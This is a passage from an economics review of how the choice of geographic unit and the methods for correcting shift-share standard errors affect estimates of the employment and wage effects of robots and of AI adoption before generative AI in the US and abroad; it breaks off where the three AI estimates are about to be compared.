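The usual standard errors are too small because areas with similar industries also have similar surprises, meaning employment changes that the regression doesn't explain. In the simplest case, with no control variables and everything measured as a deviation from its average, the standard error that treats areas as independent is

√(Σ_c E_c² × e_c²) / Σ_c E_c²

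where E_c is exposure and e_c is the surprise in area c. Adão and colleagues replace the top of this formula:

√(Σ_i g_i² × R_i²) / Σ_c E_c², with R_i = Σ_c s_ci × e_c

As before, g_i is industry i's gain in robots and s_ci is its share of employment in area c. R_i adds up the surprises in all areas, giving more weight to areas where industry i has a larger share of employment. The surprises largely cancel out if some car towns did better than expected and others did worse, but if they all did worse, the surprises add up and the standard error grows, however far apart the towns are.

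Suppose each zone consists of four counties with the same exposure and employment change. Replacing the zones with their counties adds no information, but it halves the standard error in the first formula, because the numerator doubles while the denominator quadruples. In the second formula, both quadruple, so the standard error stays the same.

### The area regression as an industry regression

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, prove that a regression across industries gives exactly the same coefficient as a shift-share regression across areas. For each industry, the researcher averages the employment changes and exposures of all areas, giving each area a weight based on how many of the industry's jobs it has. The researcher then compares industries that gained many robots with industries that gained few.

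The earlier four-county example can illustrate this. Suppose a robot-heavy industry gained 10 robots per thousand workers and accounts for 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of jobs in the four counties. The only other industry gained none. The counties' exposures are then 0, 2, 4 and 6, as before. If all four have the same number of jobs, the averages (rounded) are:

| | Robot-heavy industry | Other industry | Difference |
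|---|---|---|---|
| Employment change, either map | −2.17 | −1.21 | −0.95 |
| Exposure, from counties | 4.67 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Exposure, from zones | 4.33 | 2.43 | 1.90 |

Dividing the differences gives −0.95/2.38 = −0.4 for counties and −0.95/1.90 = −0.5 for zones, the same slopes as before. But with either map, the estimate rests on one comparison between two industries. If the robot-heavy industry was also losing customers, a researcher couldn't tell from either map, even after dividing the four counties into forty smaller areas.

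With the robot data, there are 19 industries to compare, whatever the areas. The weight on each industry may not change either. If the researcher weights areas by total employment, in the same year as the industry shares, each industry's weight is proportional to its national employment. In an unweighted regression, the weight is the industry's average local share, which does depend on the map. An industry spread over many small rural counties counts for more when each of those counties is an observation. (Acemoglu and Restrepo weight by 1990 population and use shares from 1970, so in their case the weights would stay only roughly the same.)

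The choice of unit does change the area around each plant that the averages cover. For the car industry, a county regression uses employment in the counties where car workers have their jobs, while a zone regression uses employment in the whole labor market around them. Choosing a unit therefore mainly means choosing which effects to count. In their later practical guide, Borusyak and colleagues warn that a study with few shocks has few real comparisons, however many areas it covers.

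### The weight of the car industry

The 19 industries don't count equally, and *Bartik Instruments* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift, 2020) shows how much each one contributes. A researcher could estimate the effect of robots from one industry at a time, for example by using only the car industry's share of local jobs to predict exposure. The shift-share estimate is a weighted sum of these single-industry estimates. The weights, called Rotemberg weights, add up to one, although some can be negative. An early version of the paper describes them as a measure of how sensitive the result is to each industry's share.

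For a regression directly on exposure, without controls, the weight on industry i is

g_i × Cov(s_ci, E_c) / Var(E_c)

An industry therefore gets a large weight if it gained many robots and its share of jobs is high in the most exposed areas. Both are true of the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the industry's share of employment explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure across zones, and that its Rotemberg weight is between 50 and 90 percent in their main regressions. If a shock unrelated to robots moved the car-based estimate by 0.2 points, it would move the overall estimate by 0.10 to 0.18 points. They acknowledge that their estimate is sensitive to other shocks in car-making areas.

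The weights can change with the geographic unit because the covariance and the variance are both calculated across areas. Car plants may be more unevenly spread across counties than across zones, but the same may be true of chemical plants, so a county study would have to recalculate the weights.

How much a large weight matters depends on how the researcher justifies the method. If the researcher argues that areas with different industry mixes would otherwise have developed alike, a weight of 80 percent means the argument has to hold above all for car towns. If the researcher argues instead that robot growth was as good as random across industries, Borusyak and colleagues interpret the weight as leverage, like that of an outlier in any regression. Leverage alone doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the result depend on whatever else happened to that one industry.

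To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into robots in the car industry and robots in all other industries, and included both in the same regression. These are the results for 1990–2007 with all controls and state-clustered standard errors in parentheses:

| Outcome | Car industry robots | All other robots |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ratio (points), weighted by population | −0.46 (0.07) | −0.37 (0.12) |
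| Employment ratio (points), unweighted | −0.57 (0.15) | −0.45 (0.13) |
| Hourly wages (percent), weighted by population | −0.91 (0.12) | −0.72 (0.33) |
| Hourly wages (percent), unweighted | −0.91 (0.23) | −0.96 (0.38) |

The estimates in each row are similar, and the differences are not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the car industry alone doesn't produce the employment result. It is weaker evidence that all robots have the same effect, because the confidence interval for other robots in the first row is wide, from about −0.60 to −0.14. The wage evidence is less secure, because when Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the years into two periods, the weighted wage estimate for other robots is not significant (−1.14, with a standard error of 0.74).

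### Corrected standard errors in the robot study

Acemoglu and Restrepo also recalculated the standard errors of their main regressions with the method of Borusyak and colleagues, which in large samples is equivalent to that of Adão and colleagues. They found no systematic difference from the state-clustered standard errors, which they attribute to their controls already covering the most important industry shocks, such as Chinese imports. The correction matters only if areas with similar industries still have similar residuals after the controls are included, so good controls can make it unnecessary.

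Controls don't always have this effect. When Adão and colleagues adjusted their random-shock test for the standard controls in Autor, Dorn and Hanson's study of Chinese imports, clustering standard errors by state still gave false positives about 38 percent of the time. Their correction widened the confidence intervals for the actual import estimates by 23 to 66 percent, though the effects remained significant. If the confidence intervals for the robot estimates widened by 66 percent, the main employment estimate would also remain significant, but the estimate for robots outside the car industry (−0.37) would just miss significance.

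The corrected standard errors may also be too small. The theory behind them assumes many industries, none of them dominant, but the robot study has 19 and relies heavily on one. In the random-shock test with 20 industries, the basic correction still gave 12 percent false positives. That is far better than 56 percent, but it means that similar standard errors from both methods are only partly reassuring.

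A dominant industry can cause much larger errors. Adão and colleagues added everything outside manufacturing as a single industry, which accounted for 77.5 percent of the average zone's jobs. Even their corrected tests then gave false positives more than 75 percent of the time. Acemoglu and Restrepo's control for the manufacturing share helps with this problem because it removes much of the contrast between manufacturing areas and other areas. AI affects work throughout the economy, so a measure built from a few broad sectors could easily have the same problem.

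### Clustering by state, distance or industry

State clustering accounts for anything that affects a whole state, such as a tax change. It also prevents the false gain in precision from splitting a zone into identical counties, as long as the counties are in the same state. But it treats Detroit and Wilmington as unrelated. Adding large statewide shocks to the employment data, which is the situation state clustering is designed for, lowered its false positive rate only to 30 percent.

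Some county studies might instead cluster standard errors by commuting zone. If the counties within each zone are identical, this gives exactly the same standard error as a zone study that treats zones as independent. This corrects for splitting zones into counties, but that kind of zone study still had a false positive rate of 48.5 percent in the test.

Researchers can also assume that the correlation between areas fades with distance. This suits spillovers that cross zone or state borders, and the same assumption can be used for both zones and counties if the range is set in miles rather than in numbers of neighbors. Like state clustering, however, it can miss the correlation between car towns that are hundreds of miles apart. Adão and colleagues also object that the result depends on the researcher's assumption about how areas are related, which is hard to get right when many kinds of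 shocks overlap.

Clustering by geography is easier to defend if the research design relies on the local industry shares rather than on the national shocks, because areas, or groups of areas, can then count as the independent observations. But this design requires that no unmeasured industry shock affects employment through the same shares, which Borusyak and colleagues consider a strong restriction. They give the example of unobserved automation trends, which would violate it in the study of Chinese imports. Unmeasured trade shocks could violate it in a study of robots.

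Of these methods, only the industry-based one allows for correlation between distant areas with similar industries, and it works for counties as well as zones. It permits any pattern of correlation among areas, including correlation caused by commuting between neighboring counties. The researcher must either assume that shocks to different industries are independent or group related industries together. Car assembly and car parts probably belong in one group. If the data cover several time periods, an industry's shocks in different years usually belong in one group too. For AI, similar occupations tend to have similar scores, so the groups might have to be broad, which would leave even fewer independent comparisons.

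These methods also matter for testing whether county and zone estimates differ by more than chance. Both estimates use the same industry shocks, so their random errors tend to go in the same direction, and checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is a poor test. A better test is to put county and zone exposure in the same regression, as Bartik did with local job growth, and use an industry-based standard error for the coefficient on zone exposure. If zone exposure is the average of the county exposures, that coefficient is the between-zone slope minus the within-zone slope, so a value near zero means the two units give similar estimates.

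## Robot and automation studies that used other units

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in US commuting zones. Researchers who compared metropolitan areas, foreign labor markets, industries or firms have often found smaller losses, or gains. But most of them also used different years, measures of robots or outcomes, so readers can't tell from the published results how much the unit itself matters.

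### Metropolitan areas after the Great Recession

Leigh, Kraft and Lee (2020) found in *Robots, skill demand and manufacturing in US regional labour markets* that robots slightly raised manufacturing employment in 352 metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2016. An area with one more robot per thousand manufacturing workers in 2010 had about 0.2 percent more manufacturing employment by 2016. For an average area, with about 27,000 manufacturing workers, they calculate that 27 more robots came with about 65 more manufacturing jobs.

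The researchers acknowledge that commuting zones represent labor markets better, but they chose metropolitan areas for two reasons. Public data leave out many industry employment figures for small counties, and the online job ads they also used mostly cover cities. They kept only areas with at least 1,000 manufacturing job ads, so many small factory towns are missing.

Besides using a different geographic unit, the study differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's in its outcome and its exposure measure. The outcome is manufacturing employment, so job losses in shops and restaurants don't count. Exposure is measured in robots per thousand factory workers, not per thousand workers overall. In an area where factories have a tenth of the jobs, one more robot per thousand factory workers is only 0.1 more per thousand workers overall.

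Timing may matter more than either. Leigh and colleagues measured exposure by the number of robots in 2010. Car-making areas had many robots then, and the car industry was just starting to recover with federal help, so the estimated effect of robots could easily include that recovery. Leigh and colleagues think the rescue of the car companies probably helped Midwestern manufacturing. When they instead used the change in exposure from 2010 to 2015, the estimated effect of robots was close to zero.

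Their main regression also controls for the growth of each area's total employment, which robots may affect. Areas where total employment grew 1 percentage point faster had about 0.74 points more growth in manufacturing jobs. If robots reduced both total and manufacturing employment by 2 percent, the regression would attribute about 1.5 points of the manufacturing loss to slow overall growth and only 0.5 points to robots. The control would therefore hide much of the loss but would not make it look like a gain.

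Another measure Leigh and colleagues tried was the share of manufacturing job ads that list skills related to robotics. Areas where this share was one percentage point higher in 2010 had about 0.2 percent more manufacturing employment by 2016. But the skills include welding and mechanical engineering, and many welders work without robots, so the measure partly reflects demand for skilled factory workers in general.

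The Century Foundation, a think tank, studied 262 metropolitan areas from 2004 to 2017, using survey data on people with no more than a high school education. One more robot per thousand workers raised the employment rate by 1.2 percentage points among young men and 1.0 points among women aged 25 to 64. It had no clear effect on young women or older men. But it lowered the employment rate among young manufacturing workers in five Midwestern states by 3.5 points and their wages by about 4 percent.

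These regressions control for the area's unemployment rate, which creates a similar problem. If robots raise local unemployment, controlling for it removes part of their effect from the estimate. The standard errors may also be too small. The Century Foundation describes them only as "robust", and robust standard errors do not by themselves account for everyone in a metropolitan area having the same exposure.

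The Century Foundation lists the geographic unit and the sample as possible reasons why its results differ from Acemoglu and Restrepo's. But the two studies that used metropolitan areas also differ from each other, and the unit can't explain that difference. Both cover the recovery after 2009, yet one found small gains in manufacturing employment and the other found large losses among young Midwestern manufacturing workers.

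### Local labor markets in Germany and Japan

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a shift-share measure of robot exposure and found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany, but new service jobs in the same local labor markets fully offset the losses. Most of the harm fell on young people entering the labor force. Workers who already had factory jobs became more likely to stay with their employer, often because they took on new tasks in the same plant.

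The American result differs mainly outside manufacturing, where Acemoglu and Restrepo found further losses. The choice of unit could affect this comparison if new service jobs appear in a city and factory jobs disappear in a nearby district, because units that separate the two would show a gain in one and a loss in the other. But the countries also differ in how firms train workers and how easily they can dismiss them, and changing the unit would not remove those differences.

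Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019), in *Robot, Employment, and Population*, suggested that the American and German results might differ because the researchers had measured different outcomes. They used Tolbert and Sizer's method to divide Japan into 331 commuting zones, and studied 2002 to 2017. Japan's total robot stock had barely changed since the early 1990s because firms were replacing simple machines with more advanced ones. Adachi and colleagues therefore counted only articulated robots, which have at least three rotating joints and move somewhat like a human arm. To isolate the effect of better technology, they used robot shipments in Germany as an instrument.

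Zones more exposed to robots gained jobs relative to less exposed ones, especially for people without a university degree. But their population grew even more, so their employment-to-population ratio fell. For example, if a zone starts with 100,000 residents and 60,000 jobs, and jobs grow by 1 percent and the population by 2 percent, the ratio drops from 60 to 59.4 percent. Someone who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that robots had reduced the number of jobs.

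Adachi and colleagues suggest that fewer families left towns whose factories used robots, because the factories' workers supported local shops and their taxes paid for schools and hospitals. Japan's population was shrinking for most of this period, so a relative gain in population may just mean a slower decline.

This explanation doesn't work for the United States, where robots reduced the number of jobs as well as the ratio. Since exposed zones probably lost some residents too, switching from the ratio to the number of jobs would make the American result more negative. The Japanese study still shows that researchers can get opposite signs from the same zones, years and robots by choosing different outcomes.

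### Automation patents in US commuting zones

Estimates that use US commuting zones can also be positive. Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, used the same 1990 commuting-zone boundaries as Acemoglu and Restrepo and a similar outcome, but found that automation increased employment. They measured automation by counting patents rather than robots, including patents for any device or program that works without human intervention, from assembly robots to cash machines and email software.

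Mann and Püttmann classified 560 patents by hand as automation or not, then trained an algorithm to classify all 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2014. The algorithm agreed with human classifications 77 percent of the time on a separate set of patents. To measure exposure, they estimated which industries were likely to use each patent and combined the logged patent counts with each commuting zone's industry mix. American companies may invent machines in response to conditions at home, so the researchers used patents by foreigners, universities and governments as instruments.

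Over five-year periods from 1977 to 2011, one more unit of exposure raised the employment-to-population ratio by 0.36 percentage points. A unit is roughly the gap between a zone with little exposure and one with a lot. In a zone with equal employment in every industry, one unit would mean an increase from 23 to 29 automation patents a year. All of the gain was outside manufacturing. The effect on manufacturing employment was slightly negative but not significant.

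Mann and Püttmann's results conflict with the robot study less than they seem to. Their paper found job losses in machinery and transportation equipment, the industries that use the most robots. The gain in total employment was statistically significant only until the mid-1990s, and in the 2000s automation reduced manufacturing employment. Zones with many routine factory jobs also gained less. The robot study covers 1990 to 2007, so it misses most of the years when the benefits of automation patents were clearest.

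Even with the same data, the result depends on the specification. *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages* (Sequeira, Garrido and Santos, 2020) adds the square of exposure to robots to an analysis of Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, which allows the effect to change as robots become more common. In some regressions, employment fell with exposure up to a point and then rose.

For the full period from 1990 to 2007, the turning point was between 8 and 9 robots per thousand workers, and the most exposed zone had about 9, so the upward part of the curve depends on very few places. The squared term was not significant in four of the six employment regressions for this period, including the one that left out the ten most exposed zones. These results are weak evidence that more robots eventually create jobs, but a straight line may describe Detroit poorly.

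### Industries and firms

Some researchers compare industries rather than places. Graetz and Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, measuring robots per million hours worked. Leigh and colleagues summarize the study as finding that robots had no effect on total hours but slightly reduced the hours of low-skilled workers. An industry comparison includes all the firms in an industry, wherever they are, but misses how layoffs affect other industries nearby.

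In most studies of individual firms, those that adopt robots grow faster than those that don't. Adopters may be taking business from their competitors, so this comparison doesn't show how robots affect total employment. The result can therefore be consistent with the finding that robots reduce local employment.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, studied about 47,000 Dutch firms from 2009 to 2020. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, and found 218 such firms. Compared with similar firms, adopters increased their output by 14.9 percent and their total hours worked by 4.3 percent.

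A firm without robots had 6 percent fewer hours worked and 4.4 percent lower value added when the share of its industry's sales that went to competitors with robots was one standard deviation higher. A study of only the firms with robots would find their growth but miss these losses.

Firms that adopted robots at some point employed only 6.8 percent of the workers in the Dutch sample. A 4.3 percent increase in their hours is about 0.3 percent of all hours, so a fall of just over 0.3 percent at the other firms would offset it.

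Comparing adopters with their competitors can also exaggerate the adopters' growth. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and one buys robots and takes business from the other, growing to 102 workers while the other shrinks to 98. The comparison shows a gain of 4 jobs, although total employment hasn't changed. Comparing counties produces the same error when a plant moves to the county next door.

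An area study can avoid this problem even if the two firms are hundreds of miles apart, because shift-share exposure depends on an area's industries, not on which of its firms bought robots. If a car plant in Ohio installs robots and a plant in Tennessee loses orders to it, both areas count as exposed, and the regression includes both the gain and the loss. It doesn't include losses at foreign competitors, which affect employment worldwide but not in the United States.

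The Dutch estimates also differ between firms and individual workers. Adopters' total hours rose by 4.3 percent, but the hours of workers followed over time fell by about 2 percent after their firm adopted robots. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that the worker estimate leaves out new hires. A firm can therefore grow while many of its existing employees work fewer hours.

Hourly pay at adopting firms also fell by about 5 percent for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3 percent for their colleagues. Both effects were much smaller when Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same people over time, and the loss for routine workers was no longer significant. Part of the original gap arose because the firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do.

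These worker estimates can't replace a study of places. The regressions give every municipality and every industry its own intercept in each year, which removes anything that affects a whole town or industry. If robots at one plant reduce spending across town, workers at adopting and non-adopting firms there are equally affected, so comparing them doesn't show the effect.

### How much the unit could explain

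The table summarizes these studies:

| Study | Unit | Period | Exposure measure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leigh and colleagues | 352 US metropolitan areas | 2010–2016 | Robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 2010 | Manufacturing employment | +0.2% per unit; about zero with the change in exposure |
| The Century Foundation | 262 US metropolitan areas | 2004–2017 | Robots per thousand workers | Employment rate of people with at most a high school education | +1.2 points for young men; −3.5 points for young Midwestern manufacturing workers |
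| Dauth and colleagues | German local labor markets | 1994–2014 | Shift-share measure of robots | Employment | Manufacturing losses, fully offset by services |
| Adachi and colleagues | 331 Japanese commuting zones | 2002–2017 | Shift-share measure of articulated robots | Employment and population | Both rise, population more, so the ratio falls |
| Mann and Püttmann | 708 US commuting zones | 1977–2011 | Automation patents | Employment-to-population ratio | +0.36 points per unit |
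| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | 1993–2007 | Robots per million hours worked | Hours worked | No effect on the total; slightly fewer low-skilled hours |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Dutch firms | 2009–2020 | Robot imports | Hours worked | +4.3% at adopters; −6% at other firms per standard deviation of competitors' adoption |

Studies have found both positive and negative effects with each kind of American area, so the unit alone can't explain the disagreements. It could still help explain why two particular studies disagree, if changing the unit could plausibly shift an estimate enough to reverse its sign.

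The formula for between-zone and within-zone slopes gives a rough idea of what a county study would find. Suppose three-quarters of the variation in robot exposure is between zones, and the zone slope is Acemoglu and Restrepo's −0.39. For the county slope to be zero, the within-zone slope would have to be about +1.2, which means jobs would have to rise with exposure among neighboring counties three times as steeply as they fall with exposure across zones. Relocating plants or suburban growth could push the within-zone slope up, but probably not that far. A county study could easily find a smaller loss than a zone study, but a gain would be surprising.

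Switching from commuting zones to metropolitan areas mainly drops rural places. Most Americans live in metropolitan areas, so a population-weighted regression on commuting zones already depends largely on them. Rural zones could still have a large influence if their exposure varies a lot, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1990–2007 was nearly the same when small zones counted as much as large ones. The use of metropolitan areas therefore probably doesn't explain why Leigh and colleagues found a gain. The car industry's recovery and the narrower outcome are more likely explanations.

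### The missing county estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of how robots affected employment across all US counties. The closest work, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026), calculates an exposure index for 3,217 counties and county equivalents but does not estimate effects on jobs or wages.

The index by Sartor and colleagues measures what robots might do in the future. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each relates to 52 human abilities. From these ratings they calculated scores for occupations, then for 250 industries, and finally for counties, based on each county's industries in 2019. The scores leave out cost, regulation and the limits of current machines, so Sartor and colleagues describe them as an upper bound on where automation could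 affect work. The scores also don't distinguish between robots replacing workers and helping them.

Logging, mining, trucking and warehousing are among the industries most exposed to the next generation of robots, and farm work also scores high. Much of this work takes place outside metropolitan areas, so a study limited to those areas could miss many of the affected workers.

A researcher who used the index to compare counties with commuting zones would have to account for its scale. One unit is one standard deviation across counties. Averages for whole zones vary less, so if the researcher rescaled them to a standard deviation of one, a unit would represent a smaller difference in exposure. If the standard deviation across zones were 80 percent of that across counties, a true effect of −0.5 per original unit would appear as −0.4, even though the choice of geography had not changed the effect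 itself.

Industry-based measures of past robot adoption are also less accurate for small areas. Leigh and colleagues object that Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure treats a car plant in Michigan like one in South Carolina, and a small parts supplier like a large factory, although small firms adopt new technology less often. These errors partly cancel out in a commuting zone with both suppliers and large factories, but the measure is too high for a county with only a small supplier.

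They also object that the measure spreads about 50 construction robots across the whole country. This matters less because it amounts to only 0.0064 robots per thousand construction workers, which is negligible next to the differences in exposure between zones.

### A like-for-like test

To measure the effect of the geographic unit, a researcher would have to keep the data, years, exposure measure and outcome the same and change only the areas. No one appears to have published such a test for robots either. Foote and colleagues' work comes closest, but it studies Chinese imports and compares one set of commuting zones with another.

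The test would need at least four regressions:

| Counties included | Areas compared |
|---|---|
| All | Counties |
| All | Commuting zones |
| Metropolitan only | Counties |
| Metropolitan only | Metropolitan areas |

Comparing estimates for all counties with estimates for commuting zones would show the effect of merging counties. Comparing all counties with only those in metropolitan areas would show the effect of leaving out rural counties, and comparing metropolitan counties with whole metropolitan areas would show the effect of merging the counties that remain. A direct comparison of commuting zones with metropolitan areas mixes these effects.

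Acemoglu and Restrepo's period, 1990 to 2007, would be a natural choice, along with their European measure of robot adoption and their controls. The outcome could be the change in each county's private-sector jobs, divided by the county's 1990 population. Because that population is fixed, migration can't distort the zone averages. The researcher should also use 1990 population to average exposure and to weight every regression.

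Some industry figures are missing from the public county data, so the researcher would need access to the confidential records or a method of filling the gaps. Either way, the zone figures should be sums of the same county figures. Otherwise, the comparison would reflect differences in the data as well as in the geographic unit.

A second version should count employed residents instead of jobs, if county data are available. If the county and zone estimates differ for jobs but not for residents, plants that move across county lines are a likely reason. If the county estimate is closer to zero only for residents, commuting is a more likely reason.

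Repeating the zone regression on Foote and colleagues' redrawn maps would show how widely the estimate ranges when only the borders move. If the county estimate falls within that range, switching to counties changes the estimate no more than redrawing the zones can.

The same approach could help find the source of the disagreement with Leigh and colleagues. Starting from Acemoglu and Restrepo's regression, a researcher could switch to metropolitan areas, then to the years 2010 to 2016, then to manufacturing employment, and finally to Leigh and colleagues' exposure measure and controls. The order could affect how much each change seems to matter, so trying more than one order would help. If the regression still shows losses for 1990 to 2007 when it uses metropolitan areas, the gains after 2010 must come from one of the other changes.

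## Estimates of AI adoption before generative AI

Three studies have compared US commuting zones to estimate how AI and related digital technologies affected employment before generative AI came into wide use. Employment did worse in the more exposed zones in two of the studies and better in the third. Because all three use commuting zones, the choice of geographic unit cannot explain the disagreement.

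No organization counts AI systems the way the International Federation of Robotics counts robots, so each study infers where firms use them. One uses data on the specialists firms hire, another uses firms' answers to a government survey, and the third uses the wording of patents.

### Hiring of AI specialists, 2000–2020

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reason that firms can't use AI without people who know how to run it. They listed 54 software packages for handling data and running machine learning, then looked for occupations whose job ads often ask for at least two of them. Of these they kept the ones that draw on degrees in computing, mathematics or operations research. That left 19 occupations, including data scientists, programmers and web developers. A zone's AI adoption over a decade is

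A_c = (growth in AI-related jobs in zone c) / (all jobs in zone c in 2000)

A local boom could increase both AI hiring and total employment, so they use a shift-share measure as an instrument:

E_c = Σ_i s_ci × g_i

Here s_ci is industry i's share of the zone's jobs in 1980, and g_i is the national growth in the industry's AI-related jobs over the decade, divided by its total employment in 2000. There are 188 industries, compared with 19 in the robot data.

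The main regression covers 722 zones over two decades, 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. One more AI-related job per 100 initial jobs lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 1.59 percentage points relative to other zones, with a standard error of 0.38. If half the residents have jobs, that is about three fewer jobs in total for each additional AI-related job.

The study's best-known number, 0.6 points, is an estimate of how much more the employment ratio of the average zone would have risen if the zone had adopted no AI. The ratio actually rose by about 3 points per decade. Bonfiglioli and colleagues warn that the estimate is not a true counterfactual, because a regression across zones gives only relative effects.

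The average effect of 0.6 points also depends on average adoption of about 0.4 percent of initial employment per decade. The same draft puts the 19 occupations at about 0.14 percent of national employment in the 2000s and a little over 0.2 percent in 2020, shares much too small to allow that much growth. They are probably too low by a factor of about ten, because software developers alone are around 1 percent of American workers. If the shares were right, the average effect would be far below 0.6 points.

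Their model gives a condition for AI to reduce local employment. Let π be the cost of a worker relative to AI for the same task, γ the boost that AI gives to the productivity of everything else, and α the share of revenue that pays for tasks rather than for other capital. Employment rises only if

(α × ln π + γ) / (1 − α) > 1

If wages don't adjust, then with α = 0.6 and no general boost, AI reduces employment unless π exceeds 1.95, which means saving at least about half the cost of labor.

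The sign of the estimate holds up well:

| Change to the main regression | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.59 (0.38) |
| No control variables | −0.67 (0.16) |
| An intercept for each state | −1.53 (0.39) |
| An intercept for each zone | −1.30 (0.44) |
| Without the tenth of zones with the most adoption | −2.54 (1.27) |
| Without the tenth of industries with the most AI hiring | −1.95 (0.66) |
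| Earlier employment changes (1980–2000) as the outcome | 0.25 (0.17) |

The last row is reassuring because it shows no sign that the exposed zones were already falling behind. The size of the effect is less certain, since adding the controls more than doubles the estimate. It therefore depends heavily on which zones the regression treats as comparable. Bonfiglioli and colleagues also computed confidence intervals with the industry-based method, which were close to those from clustering by state.

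Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues report the same pattern of effects in the abstract of the journal version, *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2025).

A more basic objection is that the measure includes many people who never worked on AI. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the 19 occupations are essentially all computer and mathematical jobs except actuaries. And if a bank in Ohio uses AI that programmers in San Francisco wrote, the measure places the adoption in San Francisco rather than Ohio.

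Three of Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results help test whether a general computing boom explains their estimate. When they count only data scientists, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase is again about 1 point. The coefficient is much larger, at −17.3, because there are so few data scientists. Controlling for investment in software, computers and communication equipment hardly changes the result. The regression without the industries that hire the most AI specialists also excludes many of the firms that build AI for others. Together, these results make a general computing boom a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the remaining programmers were working on AI.

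### Firms that report using AI, 2010–2021

Huang measures adoption more directly, with a Census Bureau survey that asked firms which technologies they used in 2021. Exposure is

E_c = Σ_i s_ci × a_i

where s_ci is the industry's share of local jobs in 2010 and a_i is the share of its firms that use AI. The survey covers machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, and a_i is the average of the five adoption rates. Data processing has the highest rate, at 6 percent. Huang assumes that no firm used AI in 2010, so the 2021 level is also the change.

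The instrument replaces the American adoption rates with European Union rates from the same year, and the 2010 job shares with 1990 shares. This closely follows the design of the robot study.

Across 722 zones, one more adopting firm per thousand lowered the employment ratio of working-age people by 0.75 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered it by 0.98 points and annual wages by 2.3 percent. The wage estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimate for hourly wages is not significant at all. (Huang also uses the local estimates in a national model, in which AI can raise or lower total employment.)

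The employment effect seems very large for so little adoption. One standard deviation of exposure is only about 1.3 firms per thousand. In a zone with 100,000 working-age residents and 3,000 firms, which is close to the national ratio, about four more firms would use each technology, or at most twenty firms in total if none used more than one. The estimate implies 976 fewer people with jobs there, or about 50 per firm even with twenty adopters. That is possible if the adopters are big employers, but exposure may also reflect other characteristics of these zones.

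Huang tests for this by using the employment change from 1980 to 2010 as the outcome. The coefficient is 2.2, compared with −7.5 in the main regression, and is not significant. But the standard error is 4.7, so the confidence interval is about −7 to 12. This test is much weaker than the one in the study of AI specialists because it can't rule out an earlier decline almost as large as the main estimate, though over thirty years instead of eleven.

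Huang clusters standard errors by state, which can make them too small. The main coefficient is 2.45 times its standard error, so it would no longer be significant at the 5 percent level if the correct standard error were more than 25 percent larger. The correction by Adão and colleagues widened the confidence intervals for the effects of Chinese imports by about 25 percent or more.

The estimate is otherwise fairly stable. It is −7.1 if the period ends in 2019, before the pandemic, and −9.0 without the most exposed 1 percent of zones. Using industry shares from 1995 in the instrument gives −5.7, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

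### Patents that match an industry's work, 2012–2019

Prytkova and Petit (2025), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, study a much broader set of inventions. They sorted patents into 40 technologies, including machine learning but also 3D printing, electric vehicles, mobile payments and online shopping. A language model turned each patent title and each official industry description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more similar the two lists, the more relevant the invention is to the industry. After giving more weight to patents with many citations, they averaged the scores over all 40 technologies:

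E_c = Σ_i s_ci × r_i

Here r_i is the industry's average score and s_ci is its share of local jobs in 2010. The score measures whether an industry could use a technology, not whether any firm did.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the employment-to-population ratio by an estimated 0.67 points across 741 zones, with a standard error of 0.11. Median earnings rose by about 2 percent.

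Prytkova and Petit's instrument is the same measure without American patents. Its correlation with the original is 0.99, so using it changes almost nothing. It guards against the possibility that American inventors were responding to conditions at home, but not against the possibility that industries with high scores, such as professional services, were growing for other reasons in these years. Prytkova and Petit also use fewer controls than the other two studies, with none for robots or Chinese imports, and they don't report a test on employment before 2012.

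They use the more cautious version of Adão and colleagues' standard errors, which matters because the final measure has only 20 broad industries. Given how employment is spread across them, these are equivalent to about 13 industries of equal size.

The positive result also depends on how much the small zones count:

| Zones and weights | Effect of one standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| All 741, weighted by population | 0.67 (0.11) |
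| All 741, unweighted | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Without the smallest 10 percent, unweighted | 0.48 (0.12) |
| Without the smallest 20 percent, unweighted | 0.74 (0.06) |

Prytkova and Petit describe the smallest zones as outliers, which may be right, since survey data are noisiest there. But the unweighted estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, so digital technologies may have had little effect on employment in remote places. An unweighted county regression could therefore miss the employment gain that a study of metropolitan areas would probably find.

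The estimate covers all 40 technologies together, not AI alone. The group that contains machine learning, along with virtual reality and medical imaging, has an effect of +0.41 points when estimated on its own. With exposure to the other technologies held constant, the effect is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.15. Zones exposed to one digital technology tend to be exposed to the rest. The regression therefore can't separate the technologies' effects well, and the study doesn't show that AI created jobs.

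### The same unit, opposite signs

The raw coefficients are −1.59, −7.51 and 0.67, but they refer to different units of exposure. Converting them to the effect of one standard deviation makes them easier to compare:

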